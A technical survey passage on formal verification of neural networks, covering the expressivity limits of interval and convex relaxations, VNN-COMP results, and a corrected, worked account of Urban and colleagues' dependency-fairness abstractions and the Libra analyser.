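Monotonicity can also be lost. A best transformer never gives a larger result for a smaller input, because α, F and γ all preserve order, but DeepPoly can. For x from −2 to 2, it uses the lower line y ≥ 0, so its lower bound on ReLU(x) is 0. For x from −1 to 2, a range inside the first, it uses the line y ≥ x, so its lower bound is −1. Dividing a region into smaller ones can therefore make an individual bound worse, and a tool that relies on division has to allow for this.

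### What networks can make provable

Analysts can reduce false alarms by using more precise shapes or by changing the network, since an analysis can give very different bounds for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there can be written as ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) or as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For x from −1 to 1, interval analysis gives a range of −1 to 2 for the first formula and the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second.

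Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use two encodings of the same function to motivate a general theorem. Let f be a continuous real-valued function on a closed, bounded set Γ, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ, with l and u the minimum and maximum of f on B,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where n♯ is interval analysis of n. For a box that contains a single point, this says that n approximates f to within δ.

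The proof cuts f horizontally into thin slices and builds a small network for each slice out of local bumps. Clipping keeps the computed range of each slice within the slice's height, and at most four slices can contribute to the error. So for every accurate and robust classifier, there is a nearly identical network that intervals can prove robust, up to δ. The theorem doesn't limit the size of that network or show whether training can find it. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more efficient construction, extends the result to other activation functions, and proves hardness results for building such networks. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) studies networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic.

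The error δ cannot always be removed. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where a classifier must return a negative, a positive and a negative number. The points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust for every radius below 1, as the function 1 − |x| is. But no feed-forward ReLU network, of any size or shape, lets interval analysis prove robustness at all three points for every radius below 1.

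The proof uses the fact that a continuous classifier that is robust in this way must equal 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same value v at two points on a line, then interval analysis of some interval strictly between them gives a range that includes v. So the range computed for some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 includes 0. This interval lies within some radius below 1 of the middle point, where the analysis should have returned only positive numbers.

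This is compatible with the approximation theorem. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.9, some continuous function is 1 near the middle point and −1 near the others, and the theorem supplies a network that interval analysis can verify at that radius. Covering all radii below 1 at once, where the margin shrinks to zero, is impossible. Mirman and colleagues use their result to explain why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. That explanation is weak for image classifiers, which have to be robust only within a small fixed radius, unless images of different classes are barely more than two radii apart.

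Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger, because it holds at a fixed radius. The data are points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between 1 and −1. For any radius α with 0 < α ≤ 1, no such network can fit ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points and also be proved robust at that radius by interval analysis. At α = 0.5, this rules out nine or more points. One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of these points robustly, so the limit comes from interval analysis.

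### Convex shapes have limits too

DeepPoly's two lines simplify the *triangle relaxation*, which keeps both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, along with the upper one. The triangle is the tightest convex description of a ReLU considered alone. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which continuous functions with finitely many linear pieces can be computed by a network that a given analysis bounds exactly on every box. For functions of one input, such networks exist under interval analysis for all monotone functions but not all convex ones, and under DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation for both classes. Relaxations that treat several ReLUs of a layer jointly allow such a network for every one of these one-input functions.

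Even the triangle relaxation can fail to give the exact range of the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network computes max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y from 0 to 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function does better on every box. Near a suitable point on the line x = y, the input to each ReLU either keeps its sign or changes sign exactly on that line. A linear term and a single ReLU(x − y) can replace the whole network there without making the analysis less precise, and the only such formula for the maximum is the one above. Because the maximum is non-decreasing in both inputs, running the network at the box's lower and upper corners would give the exact range.

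Analyzing more units together avoids the problem in this example. The constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y holds because x is at most 1, and it bounds the output by y + (1 − y) = 1. The triangle relaxation cannot use this constraint because the constraint involves y as well as the ReLU's own input, x − y.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that treating units jointly does not remove the problem in general. They study the most precise convex analysis that takes one layer at a time, with no limit on how many units it considers together. For any input polytope and any error T, there is a ReLU network whose computed lower bound is at least T below its true minimum. The network |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| from the discussion of AI2 shows why. Any convex description of the pairs (a, b) must include (0.5, 0.5), and later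 layers cannot remove that point. The true minimum is 0.5 but the computed bound is at most 0, and multiplying the output by a constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

Treating several layers together does not help either, unless the analysis treats all of them. If it can consider only a fixed fraction of the layers at once, such as 90%, then adding enough layers that pass their values on unchanged puts the two halves of the example too far apart for any group to include both. Mao and colleagues conclude that no convex relaxation is a complete verifier by itself. They formalised their proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

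They also describe two ways around the limit. The first is to rewrite the network as one that has the same outputs on the given inputs and that the strongest layer-by-layer convex analysis bounds exactly. Such a rewrite exists for every ReLU network, but the theorem gives no method for verification. Its construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, which must be known in advance. The second is to divide the input region until every layer's reachable set is convex on each part. Every modern complete verifier does this in some form.

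### The best verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The leading tools combine DeepPoly's lines with case splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. The tool first tries to prove the property for the whole region. If that fails, it picks an unstable ReLU and treats the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, since the ReLU is linear in each. It repeats this on each unresolved case. Once no ReLU is unstable, the network is linear and the bounds are exact, so the procedure ends with a yes or a no. Splitting n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, so success depends on how early the bounds settle each one.

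The strongest tool is α,β-CROWN. Its basic bounds come from CROWN, which Baader and colleagues call mathematically identical to DeepPoly. It tightens these bounds by adjusting the lower slopes λ with gradient ascent instead of fixing them at 0 or 1. It also builds the conditions from case splits into the linear bounds, adds constraints that exclude impossible points, and runs on GPUs.

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. For the 2026 edition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample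 earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. In the main track, the leading tools did as follows:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1982 | 1182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1947 | 1161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1586 | 1093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1639 | 998 |

Vibecheck, a verifier whose developers had AI write the code, came second. Ladner and colleagues note that, as in the year before, the best tools all propagate linear bounds on GPUs within a branch-and-bound search.

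A new set of problems shows which cases still take too long to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for provable robustness with recent methods, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

| Images and radius ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
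|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The timeouts explain only part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy. For the wide network at radius 2/255, certified accuracy would still be below 75% even if every unfinished case turned out to be robust. At radius 8/255, the tool gave an answer for almost every image, so most of the gap comes from images on which the network is not robust. In 2019, Baader, Mirman and Vechev reported that the best certified result at that radius was 32.04%, for a network with 49.49% accuracy. Over the next seven years, accuracy rose by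 about eight points and certified accuracy by about three. Verifiers improved greatly in that time, but they can certify a network only on inputs where training has made it robust.

### Why reachable outputs cannot decide fairness

A robustness verifier can prove fairness for one amount at a time by letting age range from 0 to 1 and checking that the network gives only one class. But there are infinitely many amounts, so the verifier has to take an interval of them at once, and the network may legitimately give different classes to different amounts in that interval.

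Suppose a fair credit network approves an applicant exactly when its margin, 0.6 − amount, is at least 0. On the box with amounts from 0.59 to 0.61 and all ages, this margin takes every value from −0.01 to 0.01. A second network with the margin 0.01 − 0.02·age has the same set of reachable outputs on this box, but it approves the younger half of the applicants and denies the older half. Only the first network is fair, so even an exact computation of the reachable outputs cannot decide fairness on the box.

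Splitting the box settles every piece that lies wholly on one side of 0.6. A piece around 0.6 always remains, however small, and the first network reaches both classes there. Comparing two runs directly would avoid this problem, but version 1.0 of the competition's specification language could not express properties that apply the same network twice. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows a specification to declare several networks. The alternative is to keep one copy of the network and record which inputs lead to each class.

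## Three abstractions for dependency fairness, 2020

A record of which inputs lead to each class is enough to decide dependency fairness, and it is much smaller than the set of all traces. Urban and colleagues derive this record from the collecting semantics with three abstractions, which group the traces by class, reduce each trace to its input and class, and divide the inputs into cells that an analyser can check independently. Each abstraction is exact for fairness, but the printed proofs of the main equivalences cover only one direction, and some definitions need correcting.

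### Fairness on a chosen set of inputs

The user first chooses which inputs are sensitive. In the credit network, the sensitive input is age, but the user could also choose a ZIP code that stands in for age. Deleting the age input would make any network fair with respect to age by definition, yet the network could still treat older people differently based on their ZIP code. Urban and colleagues add that a lender may legitimately need the age input, for example if its policy allows different treatment above a certain age.

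This notion of fairness comes from *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra and others, 2017), where it is called "causal fairness". In the published version of their paper, Urban and colleagues rename it dependency fairness because it doesn't presume a causal model. They chose this notion partly because checking it doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. They also call it stronger than notions of fairness that compare groups. This is true if the sensitive inputs are statistically independent of the others, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a network that ignores age and approves every amount up to 0.6 approves older applicants less often if they tend to ask for more.

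Let V be the set of sensitive values to compare, such as all ages from 0 to 1. For an input s and a value v in V, let s[v] be s with its sensitive value replaced by v. The *line* of s is the set of all s[v]. If the credit network's inputs are plotted with amount on the horizontal axis and age on the vertical axis, these lines are vertical.

Let Y be the set of inputs under study, which has to consist of whole lines. For example, to find out whether a network discriminates by gender among Hispanic people over 45, Y should contain all inputs that describe Hispanic people over 45, with every gender. Write ⟦M⟧^Y for the set of runs of M that start in Y. Then M is fair on Y when ⟦M⟧^Y is a member of

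P = { T | for every t ∈ T and every v ∈ V, some t′ ∈ T has t′₀ = t₀[v] and the same class as t }.

T ranges over all sets of traces that start in Y. The inputs from which T reaches a given class must form whole lines. This is Urban and Müller's definition of an unused input, with all sensitive inputs changing together. For a network, it is equivalent to the agreement form F, in which any two runs from the same line have the same class.

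This definition differs from the printed one in two ways. First, the printed property contains only sets ⟦M⟧^Y that come from actual networks. If a network approves some inputs and denies others, and we separate the two groups of runs, the approved runs alone do not cover Y. The printed property excludes them because they are not the full set of runs of any network. P therefore includes every set of traces that meets the condition.

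Second, Urban and colleagues divide the values of a continuous input such as age into ranges and require only that each outcome be possible from somewhere in each range, which is a weaker property. Suppose the ranges are 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and a network approves exactly the applicants whose age is between 0.25 and 0.75. Both ranges contain approved and denied applicants, so age counts as unused even though it alone determines the decision. P treats every age as a separate value, which rules this network out.

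### The credit network's decision boundary

The credit network is small enough to work out all its decisions by hand. Write c for the amount and a for the age, both between 0 and 1. The network approves when the margin, approve − deny, is at least 0:

margin = 1.16·x21 + 0.07·x22 − 0.90.

Suppose first that x11 is off, which is the case while 0.99a ≤ 0.63 + 0.31c. Then x21 = 1.21·x12, and x22 = 0.69·x12 − 0.39 as long as this is positive. Substituting both into the margin gives

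margin = 1.452·x12 − 0.927,

which is 0 at x12 = 0.639. If x22 is off, x12 is at most 0.565 and the margin is at most −0.1, so the network denies the request. Since x12 = 1.88 − 1.25c − 0.64a, the boundary is the line

1.25c + 0.64a = 1.24.

For an amount of 0.6, this puts the change of class at an age of about 0.77. Running the network on either side of that age confirms it:

| Unit | Amount 0.6, age 0.7 | Amount 0.6, age 0.8 |
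|---|---|---|
| x11 | 0 | 0 |
| x12 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| x21 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| x22 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| margin | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| class | approved | denied |

Following the boundary towards smaller amounts, x11 switches on at an amount of 0.575 and an age of 0.816. From there the same substitution, now with a positive x11, gives margin = 1.482 − 1.973c − 0.426a. With age on the vertical axis, the boundary is therefore more than twice as steep from there on, and it reaches age 1 at an amount of 0.535. At the other end, it reaches age 0 at an amount of 0.993. So the network approves everyone below 0.535 and denies everyone above 0.993, and in between the decision depends on age:

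| Amount | Approved ages | Denied ages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | all | none |
| 0.55 | up to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| 0.60 | up to 0.77 | above 0.77 |
| 0.75 | up to 0.47 | above 0.47 |
| 0.90 | up to 0.18 | above 0.18 |
| 1.00 | none | all |

Urban and colleagues report bias for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75. The lower end matches this calculation, but the bias continues to 0.993, beyond the point where their example analysis stops. They also place the change of class for an amount of 0.75 at an age of 0.51 instead of 0.47. Rounding their weights to two decimals could explain this gap if most of the errors shift the result in the same direction.

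In the example, x12 has a bias of 1.68 in the published paper's figure but 1.88 in the conference slides by Urban and colleagues and in Urban's lectures. With 1.68, denials would begin at an amount of 0.39, inside the half of the input space that the paper certifies as fair, so 1.88 must be the right value.

### Grouping the runs by class

For a set of traces T and a class o, let T_o be the set of runs in T that end in class o. The first abstraction splits every set of traces into these blocks:

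α₁(S) = { T_o | T ∈ S and o is a class }, γ₁(A) = { T | T_o ∈ A for every class o }.

In the abstract domain, every set in a collection contains runs of only one class. Both domains are ordered by ⊆. The conditions α₁(S) ⊆ A and S ⊆ γ₁(A) both mean that every block of every member of S belongs to A, so the two maps form a Galois connection. Applying α₁ to the collecting semantics of M on Y gives the *outcome semantics*. For the credit network, this is a collection of two sets, the approved runs and the denied runs.

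The abstraction is exact for fairness if γ₁(α₁(P)) = P. In any Galois connection, P ⊆ γ₁(α₁(P)), so only the other inclusion needs a proof. Let T be any element of γ₁(α₁(P)). By definition, each block T_o is a block of some set Q in P. As in Urban and Müller's definition for general programs, a set has property P exactly when each of its blocks does. Each T_o therefore has property P because Q does, so T has it too.

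The proof depends on using P instead of the agreement form F. Every single-class block satisfies F, so the closure γ₁(α₁(F)) contains every set of traces, including the unfair pair {A, B} from the first section. A network satisfies P if and only if it satisfies F, but the outcome abstraction is exact only for P.

### Keeping only inputs and classes

The second abstraction discards the computation between the input and the class. For a set of traces T, let

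d(T) = { (t₀, class of t) | t ∈ T },

and apply d to each member of a collection:

α₂(S) = { d(T) | T ∈ S }, γ₂(A) = { T | d(T) ∈ A }.

This is an elementwise abstraction, so the two maps form a Galois connection. Applying it to a network gives the *dependency semantics*, which shows what class each region of the input space leads to. For the credit network, the boundary calculated above separates two such regions.

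In the printed formula, each pair contains the initial state and the entire final state. A state in the paper assigns a value to every unit, so the final state still includes the hidden values. The formula therefore discards much less than the accompanying text suggests. The text describes the result as dependencies between initial states and outcomes, which is what d computes. In the 2024 lectures, Urban also labels the last component of a trace as the classification.

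For the chain to stay exact, α₂ must be exact for α₁(P), the collection of single-class sets of traces that have property P. Suppose T lies in γ₂(α₂(α₁(P))), so that d(T) = d(Q) for some Q in α₁(P). Take a run t in T with class o, and a value v. The pair (t₀, o) belongs to d(Q), so Q has a run from t₀ with class o. Since Q has property P, it also has a run from t₀[v] with class o. The pair (t₀[v], o) is therefore in d(Q), which equals d(T), so T has such a run too. Hence T has property P. All its runs have the same class, so it belongs to α₁(P).

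### Dividing the inputs into cells

The regions of a large network have complicated shapes, and an analyser can only compute them piece by piece. The third abstraction prepares for this. Let the *cells* be subsets of Y that together cover Y. For a set of pairs R and a cell I, let R^I contain the pairs in R whose input lies in I. Then

α₃(S) = { R^I | R ∈ S and I is a cell }, γ₃(A) = { R | R^I ∈ A for every cell I }.

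These maps form a Galois connection for the same reason as α₁ and γ₁. Applying α₃ to the dependency semantics gives the *parallel semantics*, which has one set of pairs for each combination of a class and a cell. Urban and colleagues call the method "perfectly parallel" because an analyser can process the cells at the same time without exchanging information between them.

The abstraction is exact for fairness if every cell consists of whole lines. After the first two steps, the property α₂(α₁(P)) contains exactly the single-class sets of pairs whose inputs form whole lines. Let R be a single-class set in γ₃(α₃(α₂(α₁(P)))). Each part R^I is the part of some member of α₂(α₁(P)) that lies in some cell. The member's inputs and the cell both consist of whole lines, so their intersection, which is the set of inputs of R^I, does too. Since the cells cover Y, R is the union of its parts, so its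 inputs also form whole lines and R belongs to α₂(α₁(P)).

A small example shows all the levels together. Let Y contain only the amounts 0.5 and 0.75, each with the ages 0 and 1, and let each amount be a cell.

| Level | What it contains for the credit network |
|---|---|
| Collecting semantics | one set with four traces, including all hidden values |
| Outcome semantics | a set of three approved traces and a set of one denied trace |
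| Dependency semantics | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0) lead to approval; (0.75, 1) leads to denial |
| Parallel semantics, cell 0.5 | (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) lead to approval |
| Parallel semantics, cell 0.75 | (0.75, 0) leads to approval; (0.75, 1) leads to denial |

In the cell for 0.5, the approved inputs form a whole line. In the cell for 0.75, each class has only half of the line, which makes the network unfair.

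### The missing half of the proofs

Together, the three steps give the main theorem:

M is fair on Y ⇔ α₃(α₂(α₁({⟦M⟧^Y}))) ⊆ α₃(α₂(α₁(P))).

Urban and colleagues state one such equivalence for the dependency semantics and another for the parallel semantics. Both printed proofs assume that M is fair and conclude that the abstract inclusion holds. That direction requires only that each α preserves inclusion, so it holds for every property, even if the abstraction is not exact. The same argument would apply to the requirement that no hidden value exceed a limit, but the equivalence is false for that requirement because the dependency semantics does not contain hidden values. The published version contains the same proofs.

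A certificate of fairness relies on the other direction, from the abstract inclusion to the fairness of M. The exactness results supply it. Suppose that the abstract inclusion holds. By the defining conditions of the three Galois connections,

{⟦M⟧^Y} ⊆ γ₁(γ₂(γ₃(α₃(α₂(α₁(P)))))).

Since α₃ is exact for α₂(α₁(P)), the right-hand side equals γ₁(γ₂(α₂(α₁(P)))). Since α₂ is exact for α₁(P), this equals γ₁(α₁(P)), which equals P. So ⟦M⟧^Y is in P, and M is fair on Y. The same argument without α₃ proves the missing half for the dependency semantics.

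Another problem is that the order on collections is undefined where the theorem needs it. Urban and colleagues replace ⊆ with a pointwise order, in which a collection A lies below a collection B if, for each class, "the only non-empty set" of A for that class is included in the one of B. This works for the semantics of one network, which has at most one such set per class. But the theorem compares the network with α₁(P), which has many. For approval alone, α₁(P) contains the set of all approved runs, the set of approved runs with amounts up to 0.6, and infinitely many others.

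The paper's corollaries use ordinary inclusion between collections, which requires each block of the network to be a *member* of α₁(P), and the equivalences are true for it. Requiring only that each block be a subset of *some* set in α₁(P) for the same class would not work as a repair. Every network would pass, because α₁(P) contains the set of all approved runs and the set of all denied runs.

The pointwise order does correctly describe how a network's regions relate to the enlarged regions that an analyser usually computes for each class.

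### The test for overlapping regions

Fairness needs a different test once regions are enlarged. The test so far checks whether each class's region consists of whole lines, but enlarging a region can create whole lines that were not there. For the credit network, the smallest box around the approved region contains all ages and amounts from 0 to 0.993, and the smallest box around the denied region contains all ages and amounts from 0.535 to 1. Both boxes consist of whole lines, so testing one class at a time would wrongly certify the network as fair.

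The solution is to compare the regions of different classes. Let X_o be the set of inputs in Y that M puts in class o, and let π be the map that drops the sensitive inputs. For the credit network, π keeps only the amount. Then

M is fair on Y ⇔ π(X_o) ∩ π(X_p) = ∅ for all classes o ≠ p.

Urban and colleagues again print only the argument from left to right, but both directions are short.

1. Suppose that M is fair and that some point lies in both π(X_o) and π(X_p). Then there are inputs s in X_o and s′ in X_p on the same line. Because M is deterministic, fairness means that any two inputs on the same line have the same class, so o = p.
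2. Suppose that the projections do not overlap. Take an input s in X_o and a sensitive value v. Since Y consists of whole lines, it contains s[v], and M gives s[v] some class p. Both s and s[v] project to the same point, which therefore lies in π(X_o) and π(X_p). Hence p = o, so M gives s[v] the same class as s.

The first direction requires the network to be deterministic. The second requires every sensitive value to be present in Y and every run to end with a class.

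Enlarging the regions can't make an unfair network pass this test. If each X_o lies inside a larger set Z_o, and the sets π(Z_o) do not overlap, then the sets π(X_o) do not overlap either. The two boxes around the credit network's regions share the amounts from 0.535 to 0.993, so the test raises an alarm, which is correct in this case.

With exact regions, the projections come from the boundary formulas. An amount is in the projection of the approved region if the network approves it for at least one age. The margin falls as age rises along the boundary, so age 0 is the most favourable, and 1.25c ≤ 1.24 gives c ≤ 0.993. An amount is in the projection of the denied region if the network denies it for at least one age. Denial is most likely at age 1, where 1.973c + 0.426 > 1.482 gives c > 0.535. The projections overlap for amounts above 0.535 and up to 0.993, about 46% of the range.

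The test also distinguishes the two networks from the end of the previous section, which have identical reachable outputs on the box with amounts from 0.59 to 0.61. The fair network's margin is 0.6 − amount, so it approves amounts up to 0.6 and denies larger ones, and its projections do not overlap. The unfair network's margin is 0.01 − 0.02·age. Both of its regions project to all amounts from 0.59 to 0.61, so its projections overlap.

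### Tied scores

Urban and colleagues define each outcome as the set of final states in which a given output has the highest score. If two outputs tie for the highest score, the final state belongs to both outcomes, so the test can fail for a fair network. For example, the network with the margin 0.6 − amount has equal scores for every age when the amount is exactly 0.6, so 0.6 lies in both projections.

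Assuming no ties would be too restrictive, because a network's scores change continuously with its inputs. If Y is connected and a two-class network assigns both classes to inputs in Y, the margin must equal 0 at some point in Y.

Leaving tied inputs out of both regions is unsafe. The conference slides leave them out in the credit example, where a request is approved if 1.16·x21 + 0.07·x22 is greater than 0.90 and denied if it is less. A network with the margin ReLU(age − 0.5) shows the problem. It approves everyone older than 0.5 and gives everyone else tied scores. Only the approved region is non-empty, so the test succeeds. But if the program denies requests when the scores are tied, it treats younger and older applicants differently.

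The remedy is a fixed rule for ties, such as "a tie means approval", which the program from the first section uses. Each input then has exactly one class, as the proof requires. With this rule, the fair network's approved region projects to amounts up to and including 0.6, and its denied region to amounts above 0.6.

### Why cells must not cut the sensitive input

Because of the third abstraction, the test can run in each cell separately. M is fair on Y exactly when, in every cell I,

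π(X_o ∩ I) ∩ π(X_p ∩ I) = ∅ for all classes o ≠ p.

If two inputs on the same line have different classes, the cell that contains their line contains both of them, so the test fails there. Conversely, an overlap within a cell is also an overlap within Y. The cells only need to cover Y, so neighbouring cells may share an edge, as the amounts from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 do.

With these two cells, the credit network passes on the first, where it approves everyone, and fails on the second. So its decisions are fair for all amounts up to 0.5, though not overall. Cutting the amounts at 0.535 and 0.993 instead gives three cells, and the network passes on the outer two. It fails on the middle one however finely that cell is divided, because every amount in it can lead to either decision.

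The test can succeed on a biased network if a cell contains only part of a line. With the amount fixed at 0.6, cutting age near 0.77, where the class changes, gives two cells. The network approves every applicant in the younger cell and denies every applicant in the older one. Each cell has a single outcome, so no regions can overlap and the test succeeds in both. But the network is unfair at this amount, since applicants aged 0.7 and 0.8 receive different decisions. The test doesn't detect this because no cell contains both runs.

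The cut makes the abstraction inexact. A network that approves everyone and a network that denies everyone are both fair. Restricting the first network's pairs to the younger cell gives "everyone in this cell leads to approval", and restricting the second's to the older cell gives "everyone in this cell leads to denial". The credit network's parallel semantics consists of these two sets and empty ones. All of them come from fair networks, so the abstract inclusion holds even though the credit network is unfair.

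The paper's condition on cells does not rule out this kind of mistake. Urban and colleagues call a partition of the inputs *fair* if every sensitive value occurs somewhere in every cell. This excludes the cut at age 0.77, but it allows cells that contain every age and still split a line of inputs that differ only in age. The credit network's approved and denied regions form such a partition. The approved region contains every age at amounts below 0.535, and the denied region contains every age at amounts above 0.993, so the partition counts as fair. Each cell has only one outcome, so the test succeeds in both cells even though the network is unfair.

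The condition has to be that each cell contains the whole line of each of its inputs. The paper's example satisfies it, since each of its two cells contains all ages for a single amount. The algorithm in the published version also satisfies it, because it splits cells only along non-sensitive inputs, so the mistake in the definition does not affect the tool.

The condition also limits how much splitting can achieve. A robustness verifier can split a region along any input until the bounds are tight enough. A fairness analyser that relies on this test can split only the non-sensitive inputs, so each cell spans the full range of ages, however narrow its range of amounts. For example, for amounts from 0.55 to 0.56, x11 is off for young applicants and on for the oldest ones, so the analyser has to handle both cases in one cell.

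## From the semantics to a fairness analysis, 2020 to 2026

The parallel semantics reduces dependency fairness to a test in each cell of inputs. Once the sensitive inputs are dropped, the regions that lead to different classes must not overlap. A cell such as "amounts from 0.5 to 0.75, all ages" contains infinitely many applicants, so a tool needs a finite description of those regions. Libra, an open-source analyser by Urban and colleagues, computes one for ReLU networks that classify tabular data. The user supplies the network as a Python program much like the credit program, along with a range for each input and the choice of sensitive inputs.

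The most direct method works backwards from the classes. The outputs that mean approval form a polyhedron, given by approve ≥ deny. Substituting the last layer's formulas into this inequality gives a polyhedron of values one layer earlier. Each ReLU splits the polyhedron into one part where the ReLU is on and one where it is off, so a network with n ReLUs can need 2ⁿ polyhedra for each class, or 4,096 for twelve ReLUs. On a small cell most of these are empty, because few ReLUs switch between on and off there. Libra first runs a fast forward pass to find the ReLUs that might switch, and the slower backward pass then splits only on those.

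### The forward pass and its two budgets

Libra starts with the entire input space as its only cell, and treats each cell as follows:

1. It carries the cell through the network in an abstract domain such as boxes or DeepPoly.
2. If the resulting bounds leave only one possible class, the cell is fair and needs no further work.
3. Otherwise Libra records the cell's *abstract activation pattern*, which marks each ReLU as on, off or undecided (unstable, in the sense used for DeepPoly). A cell with at most U undecided ReLUs goes on to the backward pass.
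4. Libra halves a cell with more than U undecided ReLUs along a randomly chosen non-sensitive input, and treats both halves in the same way. If the cell has already shrunk to size L, Libra sets it aside without a verdict.

The limit L makes the splitting stop. The limit U bounds the computation in the backward pass, since one pattern gives at most 2^U polyhedra per class.

For the credit network, take boxes, L = 0.25 and U = 2. Age is sensitive, so Libra can split only the amount.

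| Amounts | x11 | x12 | x21 | x22 | Undecided | What Libra does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | undecided | undecided | on | undecided | 3 | splits |
| 0 to 0.5 | undecided | on | on | on | 1 | runs the backward pass |
| 0.5 to 1 | undecided | undecided | on | undecided | 3 | splits |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | undecided | on | on | undecided | 2 | runs the backward pass |
| 0.75 to 1 | undecided | undecided | on | undecided | 3 | sets the cell aside |

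(Urban and colleagues count four undecided ReLUs in the first row, probably because the lower bound for x21 is exactly 0.) The analysis therefore covers 75% of the inputs.

In the cell from 0.5 to 0.75, the backward pass starts from margin ≥ 0 for approval and margin < 0 for denial. The two undecided ReLUs give four cases. Substituting the layers' formulas turns each case into inequalities on the amount c and the age a, in addition to the sign conditions on x11 and x22:

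| x11 | x22 | Approved if | Denied if |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 1.25c + 0.64a ≤ 1.24 | 1.25c + 0.64a > 1.24 |
| on | on | 1.973c + 0.426a ≤ 1.482 | 1.973c + 0.426a > 1.482 |
| off | off | never | always |
| on | off | never | always |

Approval thus has two polyhedra and denial has four. With the age removed, the polyhedra for approval cover all amounts in the cell, and those for denial cover amounts above 0.535. The overlap is the bias that Urban and colleagues report for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75. In the cell from 0 to 0.5, every polyhedron for denial is empty, so the network is fair there.

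Cells often share a pattern, so one backward run can cover several of them. The 2020 version of Libra also merged a pattern into any compatible one that fixes fewer ReLUs. Here the lower cell's pattern can be merged into the middle cell's, so one backward run covers both.

The bias stops at 0.75 only because of the budgets. Lowering L to 0.125 raises the coverage to 87.5%, but the last cell, which ends at an amount of 1, always keeps three undecided ReLUs. A more precise domain can't lower that count, because all three change sign between the youngest and the oldest applicants. For x12 this happens only in a tiny corner, where its sum falls to −0.01. Raising U to 3 admits the cell.

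Mazzucato and Urban (2021), in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, automate this choice. When a cell exceeds the budgets, their version of Libra alternately raises U by one and halves L, up to fixed limits. On the credit network, it analyses all inputs and reports bias for 45.76% of them, which agrees with the hand-calculated range of 0.535 to 0.993.

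### Why the certificates hold and the alarms are real

Let I be a cell, X_o the set of inputs with class o, and Z_o the union of the backward polyhedra for o, restricted to I. For soundness, every input of class o in I must lie in Z_o.

Take an input s in I with class o. Its output scores satisfy the inequality from which the backward pass starts. Suppose the values of s after some layer lie in one of the polyhedra.

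- If the layer computes weighted sums, substitution gives exactly the set of earlier values that lead into that polyhedron, so the values of s before the layer lie in the new one.
- If the layer applies ReLUs, the backward pass makes one polyhedron for each combination of on and off that the pattern allows. The forward pass is sound, so the pattern allows the combination that really occurs for s. The values of s before the layer lie in the polyhedron for that combination.

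Working backward through all the layers shows that s is in Z_o. So if the projections of the sets Z_o don't overlap, the projections of the actual regions X_o ∩ I don't either. Libra never splits a sensitive input, so the cell consists of whole lines, and in that case the network is fair on it.

This half of the argument would still hold if the backward pass enlarged its shapes. With sets of polyhedra, the converse also holds. A point in one of the polyhedra satisfies that polyhedron's sign conditions, and the decided ReLUs have their recorded sign everywhere in the cell. At that point, the network therefore computes exactly the linear function that the backward pass assumed, and the class is o. So Z_o = X_o ∩ I, and any overlap contains real pairs of applicants who differ only in their sensitive inputs and get different classes.

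Urban and colleagues call the analysis "sound, in practice also exact", referring to this equality. Because of it, imprecision in the forward pass can't cause a false alarm. If boxes mark a ReLU as undecided although it is always on, the backward pass creates an extra polyhedron that turns out to be empty. A coarse domain therefore makes the analysis slower and, when the count exceeds U, reduces its coverage, but it doesn't change a verdict.

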